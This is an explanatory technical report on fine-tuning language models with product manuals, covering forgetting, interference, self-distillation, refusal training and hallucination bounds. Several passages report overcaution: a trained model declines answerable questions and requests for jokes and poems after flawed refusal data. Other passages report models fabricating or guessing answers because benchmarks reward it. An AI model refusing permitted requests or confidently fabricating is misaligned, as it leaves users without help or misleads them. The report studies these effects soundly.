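Kaplan and colleagues followed this design in their experiment on learning formats and facts, using a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on known and unknown facts and held out other highly known facts for testing. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% while the model learned the answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off only once it had learned them all. A model trained on the known facts alone showed no such fall.

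| Training | New facts learned | Known facts in the training set | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | none given | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| All weights, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

The model kept the old facts that were in the training set but lost many of those that weren't, because training corrects errors only on the facts it includes.

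Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On held-out facts in the "maybe known" category, it dropped from 64% to 43%. A general-purpose model's knowledge of pumps and seals may well fall into this category, because its training data contains far less about specialist engineering than about famous cities.

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts, but only because the model learned almost no new ones. This method could suit an organisation that wants to teach the model only a format and will supply the manual through retrieval. However, it is unclear which weights to train. According to the paper's appendix, restricting training to the attention block is not enough and only one of its matrices should change, which contradicts the results in the table.

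### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation, which trains a model on new facts while penalising it for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the answer format, and saved a frozen copy called the teacher. They then continued training the model, now called the student, on known and unknown facts with this loss:

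loss = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is low when the student gives a high probability to the training answer. L_distill measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much that counts. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1. The second term is

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's token probabilities differ from the teacher's. For each possible token, it multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, then adds up the results. If the teacher gives Italy 0.9 and Greece 0.1, and the student has drifted to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero when the two agree. The temperature τ works as it does in text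 generation. The paper's value of 0.5 sharpens both sets of probabilities, so the comparison concentrates on the most likely tokens. The factor τ² keeps the penalty at a similar strength when the temperature changes.

The student scored 90.8% on the held-out facts, about two points below the peak, and still learned 93.4% of the new ones.

A model can learn a fact even while the loss pulls it back towards a copy that doesn't know it. With λ and τ both set to 1, the loss for a token is lowest when the student's probabilities lie halfway between those of the training answer and those of the teacher. If the teacher gave the right token a probability of 0.05, the student ends at (1 + 0.05)/2, or about 0.53. The right token is then the most probable one, but almost half of the probability is on other tokens. A model trained like this should always take its most probable token, because random draws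 would often give a wrong answer.

Methods that restrict the weights directly protected existing knowledge much less. LoRA did best among them, scoring 83.4% on the held-out facts at rank 64. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, but the model can still lose knowledge because the added matrices change its output.

### Three explanations and a test between them

Researchers have proposed three reasons why new facts do this damage. The first is that a model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. The second is that the model learns a habit from the training examples of answering every question without relying on the facts it has stored. The third is interference, in which changing the weights to store one fact also disturbs the stored facts most similar to it.

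To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places and the countries they were supposedly in. Some places had name-like labels made by recombining pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question wording and countries, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

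Learning a million new facts about places lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points when the new places had name-like labels, but by no more than 4 when they had identifiers. If capacity or habit were the cause, the damage should have been similar in both cases.

The researchers also made intermediate labels by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of an identifier. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the labels were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type.

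| Label of the new place | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting. It is much weaker evidence about the copied habit of always answering, because the model had been able to answer every test question, and the habit does no harm on such questions. It would do harm on uncovered questions, such as what torque to use for the bolts that hold the pump to the floor, but this experiment included none.

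### A worked example of interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified picture of how a model stores facts. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key, k, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each answer, such as Italy, has a direction, u. A matrix W holds the stored facts, and the score of answer y for subject x is

score = u_y · W k_x

The model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes W, which also changes the scores for Milan:

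change in the score of y for Milan = η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × [k_Bergadena · k_Milan]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives those answers for Bergadena. The first bracket is how strongly the step pushes answer y up or down, and the second is the overlap between the two keys.

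As an example with invented numbers, suppose η is 0.1, the overlap is 0.7, and the model currently gives a probability of 0.1 that Bergadena is in Greece and 0.3 that it is in Italy. If the answer directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the first bracket is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for Greece and −0.3 for Italy. For Milan, Greece's score then rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 and Italy's falls by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by 0.084.

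If that lead was 0.5, six such steps on similar new places in Greece reverse it, and the model then outputs that Milan is in Greece. With a random identifier whose overlap with Milan is 0.05, the same six steps reduce the lead by only 0.036.

In the real experiment, the new places were spread across many countries, so the pushes partly cancelled out. For M new facts, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old one as

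chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))), where S = M × the average squared overlap

Here m is the right answer's lead before training, d is the length of the keys, and g is a function that falls as the number in brackets rises. Forgetting is therefore more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the model was more confident in the old fact.

The formula predicts the order of the results better than their size. With the similarities in the table, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million random identifiers, and at most 10,000 for 10,000 invented names. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the names. Raw similarity probably overstates the overlap that matters, because a model's internal representations tend to share a large common component. Kaplan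 and colleagues use the formula only to predict rankings.

### Evidence from other experiments

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also found that learning new facts damages old ones stored in the feed-forward layers. They trained very small models (44 million weights) on made-up biographies. Fine-tuning these models on new people quickly corrupted what they knew about the original ones. As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also began giving overconfident answers about people absent from their training data.

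A larger set of experiments on made-up biographies suggests that the wording of the questions matters too. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave each person a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a model with 1.5 billion weights the facts about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of them. In variants of this fine-tuning, they replaced all the questions on one attribute with questions about people new to the model. Accuracy on that attribute for people the model already knew fell by more than half, from 55% to 25% for birth years. Accuracy on the other three attributes, for which the training data still included known people, fell by only a few points.

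The damage depended more on the mix of new and known facts within each attribute than on the overall share of new facts. A few new facts did severe damage when they were the only training examples for their attribute, but much less when the training data also included known facts for that attribute.

Dang and colleagues link the damage to attention. After learning new facts, the model attended less to the person's name when producing the answer and relied more on the surrounding words. The damage spread to questions with similar wording even when the meaning differed. Scores fell about 17 points on these questions, but only about 7 on questions with the same meaning in different words.

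This fits with interference between similar subjects. Similar wording can't be the whole cause, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question wording for random identifiers as for real places, and the damage was small. Dang and colleagues' new subjects all had ordinary-looking personal names, much like those of the people the model knew. The risk is probably greatest when both the subject and the wording are similar.

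Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested whether adding known facts to the training data helps in LoRA fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on between one and 3,000 unknown facts, either alone or with extra material. They then checked which of more than 21,000 questions had moved to a better or worse category of knowledge.

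After training on ten new facts alone, 24.5% of questions moved to a worse category (a negative shift). Adding one known fact per new fact reduced this to 18.1%, and a similar addition helped at least slightly in every larger training set. Adding ten known facts per new fact was less dependable. It increased the damage in the sets of 50, 100 and 500 new facts, and with 3,000 the model learned only 48% of what it was supposed to.

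The same study contains direct evidence for the copied habit. Before training, the model declined to answer 15% of the questions, for example by saying it couldn't find any information. After training on as few as ten new facts, it almost never declined. Some trained versions also overused a few answers. One answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, while the original model's most common answer appeared 661 times.

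Pletenev and colleagues used the lowest possible LoRA rank and a high learning rate, which may have made these effects unusually strong. Even so, the habit and interference are evidently both real. Interference makes the model answer incorrectly where it used to be right, and the habit makes it fabricate answers where it used to admit that it didn't know.

### What interference implies for manuals with similar variants

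None of these experiments used manuals, so we can only infer what they imply for manuals. Suppose a manufacturer sells two pumps, the P20 and the P21, whose manuals differ in a few figures. The question "What torque do the casing bolts on the P20 need?" differs from the same question about the P21 only in the pump's name, and the model's representations of the two pumps are probably very close. On Kaplan and colleagues' account, interference should be strongest in such cases. If the manufacturer fine-tunes a model on the P20 manual this year and on the P21 manual next year, the second round could shift many of the P20 answers towards the P21 figures.

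These errors would be hard to spot. If a model gives the P21's torque for the P20, the figure is plausible and appears in a real manual, so the mistake is less obvious than putting Milan in Greece.

Training on both manuals together should be much safer. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the model kept 99% of the known facts that were in the training set, and it learned a million identifiers in the same format without confusing them. A manufacturer that adds a manual should therefore train on the old manuals again, at least those for related machines. This makes each update more expensive, and the cost rises with the size of the catalogue.

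Learning part numbers may do more damage than the results for random identifiers suggest. Those identifiers did little damage because they looked nothing like real place names. Part numbers such as "PX-2041" and "PX-2042" don't either, so learning them may do little harm to a model's knowledge of geography. But they look very much like each other, and the experiments didn't test whether learning one batch of identifiers damages what the model learned from an earlier batch.

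When Revision B changes the torque of the casing bolts from 45 Nm to 38 Nm, the manufacturer wants the new figure to overwrite the old one. But training on that single change could also disturb the figures for other bolts on the same pump, because the subjects and wording are so similar. To detect this damage, the manufacturer would have to test the unchanged figures as well as the revised one, along with a set of general engineering questions that the model answered correctly before training.

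### Whether the damage is avoidable

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning new facts does not inevitably cause this damage, and their evidence for simple facts is good. Their main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion weights, but they found the same pattern in two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion. After ordinary fine-tuning, these two scored 11 to 12 points lower on the held-out facts than models trained only on known facts. With self-distillation, the gap was 2 to 3 points.

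The small model was also trained on 15,000 general instructions and answers, which are closer to ordinary training data. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run, while self-distillation left it 1.7 points below. The test had only 229 questions, so each one counts for about 0.4 points.

All these models are small by current standards. Dang and colleagues found severe damage even in a model of 32 billion weights, although larger models might be expected to have more room to keep facts apart. The 32-billion model lost 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute, compared with 81% at 8 billion and about 52% at 1.5 billion. They trained the two larger models with different settings, so these figures don't show that damage grows with size, but they give no sign that it goes away. This research includes no comparable test of self-distillation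 above 8 billion weights.

A simpler remedy is to finish the training with facts the model already knows. When Dang and colleagues made known facts the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well. The remedy still helped when the known facts left out one of the attributes, which suggests an organisation wouldn't need a known example of every kind of fact in its manual.

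"Self-distillation" covers several methods, and some have done badly. In one version, the model trains on answers it generates itself, with a copy that is given the correct answer acting as the teacher. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way learned poorly in unfamiliar subjects. On a software tool-use task, the method lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 53% to 35%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 66%. The paper's own variant, which trains on the given answers, reached 67%. It protected general abilities only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, with an average score of 64.8 against 64.0 on tests where the model scored 66.0 before fine-tuning.

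*MixSD* (2026) instead attributes forgetting to training on answers whose content or phrasing is improbable for the model, because these require disruptive changes to the weights. Its remedy builds each training answer by mixing tokens the model generates when given the new fact with tokens it generates without it. In a test on invented facts, ordinary fine-tuning cut an 8-billion-weight model's average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge from 72 to 46, while the best version of the remedy kept it at 72. A 1.7-billion-weight model's score fell from 57 to 14 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 40 with the remedy.

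Ordinary fine-tuning also damaged the smaller model's ability to use facts in its prompt. When the prompt contained the right facts among many others, the model answered every question correctly before training and only 9% afterwards. The 8-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 98% to 77%, while a 4-billion-weight model's improved. An organisation that plans to combine fine-tuning with retrieval should therefore check that its model can still use the passages it retrieves.

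Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination as forgetting, so their claim that the damage is avoidable applies only to forgetting. Keeping a model close to its earlier version preserves answers it already had, but can't supply a torque value that the manual leaves out. Stopping the model from inventing that value requires training it on answers that match what it knows, including "I don't know" where it knows nothing.

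## Teaching a model to decline questions it cannot answer

The pump manual gives no torque for the bolts that hold the pump to the floor, so a model asked for that torque should say it has no figure. Ordinary fine-tuning on a manual makes the model less likely to say this, because every question in the training set has an answer.

Suppose a model would begin its reply to an unfamiliar torque question with "I", as in "I don't know", with a probability of 0.2. In simplified form, one training step changes the score of each possible first token like this:

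change in score = η × (1 − p) for the token in the training answer, and −η × p for every other token

Here p is the token's current probability and η is again the learning rate. If every training answer begins with a figure, each step lowers the score of "I". Questions about casing bolts and floor bolts depend on many of the same weights, so the change carries over to questions outside the training set. This fits the result of Pletenev and colleagues, whose model almost stopped declining questions after training on ten new facts.

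An organisation might respond by adding some refusals to the training data. Becker and colleagues found that this can fail if the other answers contain facts the model doesn't know. They built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied how many of the facts in the answers the model already knew. They asked the three trained models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on known facts declined 214 times, the one trained on an equal mix of known and unknown facts 13 times, and the one trained on unknown facts 4 times.

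A likely reason is that the third model's training data included refusals to some questions it couldn't answer and confident answers to others, so its lack of knowledge did not indicate when it should decline. The experiment used one small model, with 4 billion weights, and the answers built from unknown facts were somewhat shorter.

### Removing what a model cannot recall

Becker and colleagues use the term knowledge-aligned fine-tuning for training on answers that contain only knowledge the model already has. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, checks for that knowledge one claim at a time. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits each training answer into claims and writes five differently worded questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The model to be fine-tuned answers each question twice from memory, and GPT-5-mini compares the ten answers with the claim.

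A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. On 3,467 general-purpose prompts, this cost $44, removed about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge, and produced 302 refusals.

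The method often removes true statements. One training answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The model's ten answers were all 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so the method removed the claim.

The test is also lenient for a value such as a bolt torque. It allows contradicting answers to two of the five questions, so a torque could pass even if four of the ten answers were wrong. Becker and colleagues tried a stricter version that allowed no contradictions. It kept 62% of the claims that required knowledge, compared with 79% under the original test, and raised the share of true claims in the biographies from 44% to 49%. Both runs used only 100 refusals in training.

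### What the refusals cost

The table compares the main version of Recall Rewrite with other methods on the 500 biographies. A separate model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The counts of false claims are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Training | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36% |
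| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56% |

FLAME trains a model on answers it wrote itself, on the assumption that it will write what it knows. But those answers also contain fabrications, which end up in the training data. Evidence Rewrite starts from the same kind of answers and deletes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNIT starts from the original training answers and deletes claims to which the model gives a low probability. Refusal-aware training is a simpler, related method that replaces the whole answer with "I don't know" if the model can't answer the question. This suits short answers, such as a bolt torque, better than long procedures, where the model may know every step but one.

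Recall Rewrite removed nearly four-fifths of the false claims, but also half the true ones. Most of its refusals were well placed. It declined to describe 252 people. The ordinary model had described 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it had described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer.

The trade-off was worse on a second set of 500 subjects, which were generally less obscure. Recall Rewrite lost about 1,900 true claims while avoiding about 1,300 false ones. For example, it declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although the ordinary model had made 21 claims about the drug, all true. UNIT kept as many true claims as ordinary fine-tuning on both sets, and made about a third fewer false ones on the biographies and a quarter fewer on the other subjects. UNIT may be better for someone who needs an answer to most questions,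 but it hardly ever declines.

A refusal is useful if the person asking can look elsewhere. A fitter who has the manual to hand loses a few minutes, but may be stuck without it. Recall Rewrite's standard refusal also gives no reason beyond the model having "insufficient information". The model may have failed to learn a figure that is in the manual, or the manual may not give one, so the fitter can't tell whether to open the manual or call the manufacturer.

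### Questions that have no answer

All the biographies were of real people, so each request had a correct answer. A question that the manuals don't cover is closer to those in UnknownBench, a set of tests that mixes answerable questions with questions about things that don't exist. The percentages below are calculated from the accuracy measures that Becker and colleagues report.

| Unanswerable questions | Declined, ordinary training | Declined, Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined, ordinary training | Answerable questions declined, Recall Rewrite |
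|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a false premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| About an invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite declined more of the unanswerable questions in every test, but also about twice as many of the answerable ones. Much of the change in the last row comes from the model declining more readily in general.

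Some unnecessary refusals come from mistakes in the training data. GPT-5-mini had wrongly replaced answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. The fine-tuned model then declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. An organisation using such a method should read the refusals before training on them, which is feasible when there are only about 300.

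Applied directly to a new manual, Recall Rewrite would delete the casing-bolt torque because the model can't yet recall it. Gekhman and colleagues' filtering has the same drawback. Becker and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning as a poor way to add knowledge and recommend continued pre-training or retrieval instead. An organisation that wants closed-book answers could therefore first train the model on many rewritten versions of the manual, then probe what it has learned, and finally fine-tune it on question-and-answer pairs with suitable refusals. Becker and colleagues didn't test this sequence.

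### When an answer is worth giving

How readily a model should decline depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

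p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats declining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than t.

With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. A model that is 80% likely to be right about a torque would average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points by answering, so it should answer. With t = 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points, and the same model would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3 points, so it should decline. At 97% it would average 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.4 points, so it should answer.

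An organisation can also calculate the confidence threshold from the harm and good that answers do. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is c/(1 + c). If declining also does harm, a, in the same units, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 19, the threshold is 95% for a fitter who can easily check the manual (a = 0). If being left without an answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (a = 1), the threshold is 90%.

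The same arithmetic applies to Recall Rewrite. On the less obscure subjects, it lost about 1.5 true claims for each false one it avoided. If declining does no harm itself, this is worthwhile only when a false claim does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a true one does good, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.6. A wrong bolt torque easily does that much harm, but a wrong detail in casual conversation may not.

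### Scores that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. This is the rule with t = 0, under which any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average.

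| Scoring | Model that guesses | Model that declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 70 | 60 |
| t = 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| t = 0.95 | −500 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have ranked "I don't know" below a fair answer containing fabrications. They argue that developers who train models to do well on these tests teach them to guess, and that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh this. They propose that the main benchmarks state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

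An organisation can make the same mistake with its own manual. If it compares fine-tuned versions of a model by the percentage of questions they answer correctly, it will favour the version that guesses most.

Scoring can also give refusals too much credit. One measure that Becker and colleagues report counts a refusal as a fully supported answer. Recall Rewrite raised that score on the biographies from 34 to 76, but a model that declined every request would have scored 100.

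### Confidence after training on a specialist field

The threshold rule works only if a model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. If those answers are right only 80% of the time, a model that follows the rule at t = 0.95 loses three points per answer on average. There is some evidence that training on a specialist field makes calibration worse.

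In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared a general-purpose, 8-billion-parameter Llama model with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, the models chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they judged whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand.

The general model scored 76.1% on definitions and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On spotting jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%. The medical model was also overconfident on both tasks, especially in its high-confidence answers.

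The two models made different errors on the jargon task. The medical model was wrong on 368 words that the general model got right, and 367 of these errors were ordinary words, such as "tablet", that it labelled as jargon. On these errors, its average margin between the two possible answers was equivalent to about 95% confidence. The general model was wrong on 197 words that the medical model got right, with a margin equivalent to about 84%. Keng and Sun recovered three percentage points of the medical model's accuracy by changing how much its internal components contributed to the answer, mainly by suppressing two that favoured "jargon", so at least part of the problem was a bias towards that answer.

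Keng and Sun compared only one pair of models, and the medical one's training differed in several ways, so they don't claim that specialist data caused the overconfidence. They tried to train a better-controlled version, but it wasn't reliable enough to use.

An earlier study, *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), asked models to judge whether medical answers were fabricated and allowed them to reply "not sure". Two medical models gave a definite verdict on more than 99% of answers. But the general Llama model did so on 98%, and UltraMedical on only 70%.

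When UltraMedical had to give a verdict, 56% of the answers it flagged as fabricated really were. With the "not sure" option, this fell to 49%, so its extra caution didn't help. An organisation should therefore check both how many questions its model declines and whether it would have got them wrong.

### How often leading models decline in 2026

The best current models are far more capable than those in the experiments above. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests models on difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. Declining a question doesn't change the score, so this is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5.

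Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. When the benchmark began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The best score on its leaderboards rose to 33 and then 44 before the October version, which removed questions that had become too easy.

These models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score implies that it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time and declines the rest. Artificial Analysis calls this share of wrong answers the hallucination rate and puts it at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with that model's net score, this implies that it answers about 59% of questions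 correctly and 5% wrongly.

The result changes at a stricter threshold of t = 0.95, where Gemini 4 Carbon would score about −30 and Fable 5.1 about −350. On questions this hard, both would do worse than a model that always declined, unless instructions that stated the penalty made them more cautious. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate among current models, at 4%. A low rate alone proves little, since MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier leaderboard, at 1%.

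Newer models don't always decline more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often in closed-book tests than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answers more often when unsure.

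An organisation cannot tell from these figures how a model will behave after being fine-tuned on a manual, so it should test the model before and after fine-tuning with questions the manual does not cover.

### A pump one digit away from a documented one

Suppose an organisation has fine-tuned a model on the manuals for the P20 and P21, and a fitter asks for the casing-bolt torque of a P23. Those manuals don't cover the P23, but the question differs by a single character from one the model has learned to answer.

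The studies above didn't test names this similar. UnknownBench comes closest, but its invented words look unfamiliar, which may help a model decline. "P23" looks like the names in the training data, and Kaplan and colleagues' work on interference suggests the model will represent it similarly.

Errors close to the truth are also harder to detect. Pandit and colleagues sorted fabricated medical answers by how many other models they had fooled. The answers that fooled the most models tended to be closer in meaning to the right answer, though the difference was small. GPT-4o's score for detecting fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 on the easiest group to 0.63 on the hardest.

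A confidence threshold would catch some of these errors. If the P20 needs 38 Nm and the P21 needs 42 Nm, a model asked about the P23 may divide its probability between the two figures, so that neither reaches 0.95. But if both documented pumps need 38 Nm, the model may give that figure a probability of 0.97 for the P23, and the answer passes. The figure might be right, but the manufacturer may have introduced the P23 because it has a different gasket. Asking the question several times wouldn't help either, because the model could answer 38 Nm every time, just as Becker and colleagues' model answered 27% all ten times.

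One possible remedy is to train the model on contrasting pairs. The question about the P20 keeps its answer, while the same question about a P22 or P24 gets the reply "The manuals cover only the P20 and P21." Because only the digit differs, the model has to use it to get both replies right. The organisation should then test the model on pump numbers left out of training, such as the P23, and check that it still answers questions about the P20 and P21. If the manufacturer later publishes a P24 manual, the trained refusals for that pump become wrong.

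An ordinary computer program is more dependable for checking model numbers. It can compare the number in the question with a list of documented pumps before the language model answers, and it will never confuse P21 with P23. This check wouldn't work for the floor bolts, because nobody has a list of everything the manual leaves out.

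## Whether training could remove fabricated answers altogether

None of the training methods described so far eliminated fabricated answers, and there are mathematical arguments that none could. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used statistics to derive a minimum error rate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used the theory of computation to argue that every model gets some questions wrong. Both arguments rest on assumptions that a manual only partly meets.

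### Why a model that predicts well still guesses

The statistical argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that the novel *The Shining* came out in 1977. No rule determines the date, so a model has to learn it from text. A part number is arbitrary in the same way. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules.

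Suppose a model has never seen the torque for a particular bolt, and every whole number from 1 to 200 Nm is equally likely. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction, so the model does best on average by giving each figure a probability of 0.5%. These probabilities match the real frequencies, so the model is calibrated. But if it has to produce a figure, it will be wrong 99.5% of the time.

The next step is to estimate how often the model will meet a fact it hasn't seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Kalai and Vempala combine the two steps into a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

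hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. F is the number of true facts of this type, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. The bound applies to text that a model generates without being asked anything. It also assumes that all claims missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

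In the 2025 paper that proposed the scoring rule for declining, Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to cover questions and "I don't know" responses. They compared answering with a yes-or-no task in which half the answers shown to the model are right and half are random wrong ones. The model counts as accepting an answer if its probability of giving that answer is above a set threshold. For an unseen torque, the model accepts some share q of the 200 figures, without information about which is right. It therefore accepts a wrong figure with probability q and rejects the right one with probability 1 − q. Averaged over the two halves, it misjudges (q + 1 − q)/2, or half, of the cases, whatever q is.

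The paper proves that a calibrated model's rate of wrong answers is at least about twice its rate of misjudgements. Twice a half is one, so the model gets nearly every unseen fact wrong if it answers. The full bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the share of wrong answers when questions come up as often as they do in the training data.
- N is the number of training examples.
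- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- E_min is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E_min, and compares their total probability under the model with how often they really occur.

The same theorem shows how well a calibrated model can do. With E_max as the largest number of possible wrong answers to any question, some calibrated model achieves

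err ≤ sr − sr/(E_max + 1) + 13/√N

Each of these bounds also holds with a probability of at least 99%.

### The bounds applied to a manual with 10,000 values

Suppose a manual contains 10,000 values, and the training data state 2,000 of them once and the other 8,000 six times each. That makes 50,000 examples, so the singleton rate is 2,000/50,000, or 4%. It isn't 20%, because the formula divides by the number of training examples and not by the number of distinct values. If every value is a whole number from 1 to 200, each question has 199 possible wrong answers. For a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), the bound is

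err ≥ 0.04 − 0.01 − 0.45 = −0.42

An error rate can't be negative, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The same happens with 10,000 training examples and a singleton rate of 20%. The guarantee becomes useful only for much larger training sets.

| Training examples | Answered exactly once | Singleton rate | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Error rate a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
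| 50,000 (the manual above) | 2,000 | 4% | none | 10% or less |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | none | 33% or less |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20% | 7% | 21% or less |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 20% | 18% | 20% or less |

Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound is no more useful for the manual. With 199 falsehoods for each fact, its third term alone is 300/199, or about 1.5.

A model can still be unreliable when the bound guarantees nothing. Turing's estimate of the unseen share is much more precise than the bound built on it. With 50,000 random examples, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within 2.7 percentage points of the truth. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on 50,000 help desk questions, 2,000 of which concern a value that came up only once. The estimate is then 4%, so if next year's questions follow the same pattern, between about 1% and 7% of them will concern values that the training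 data never mentioned. A model that answers these from memory will get nearly all of them wrong.

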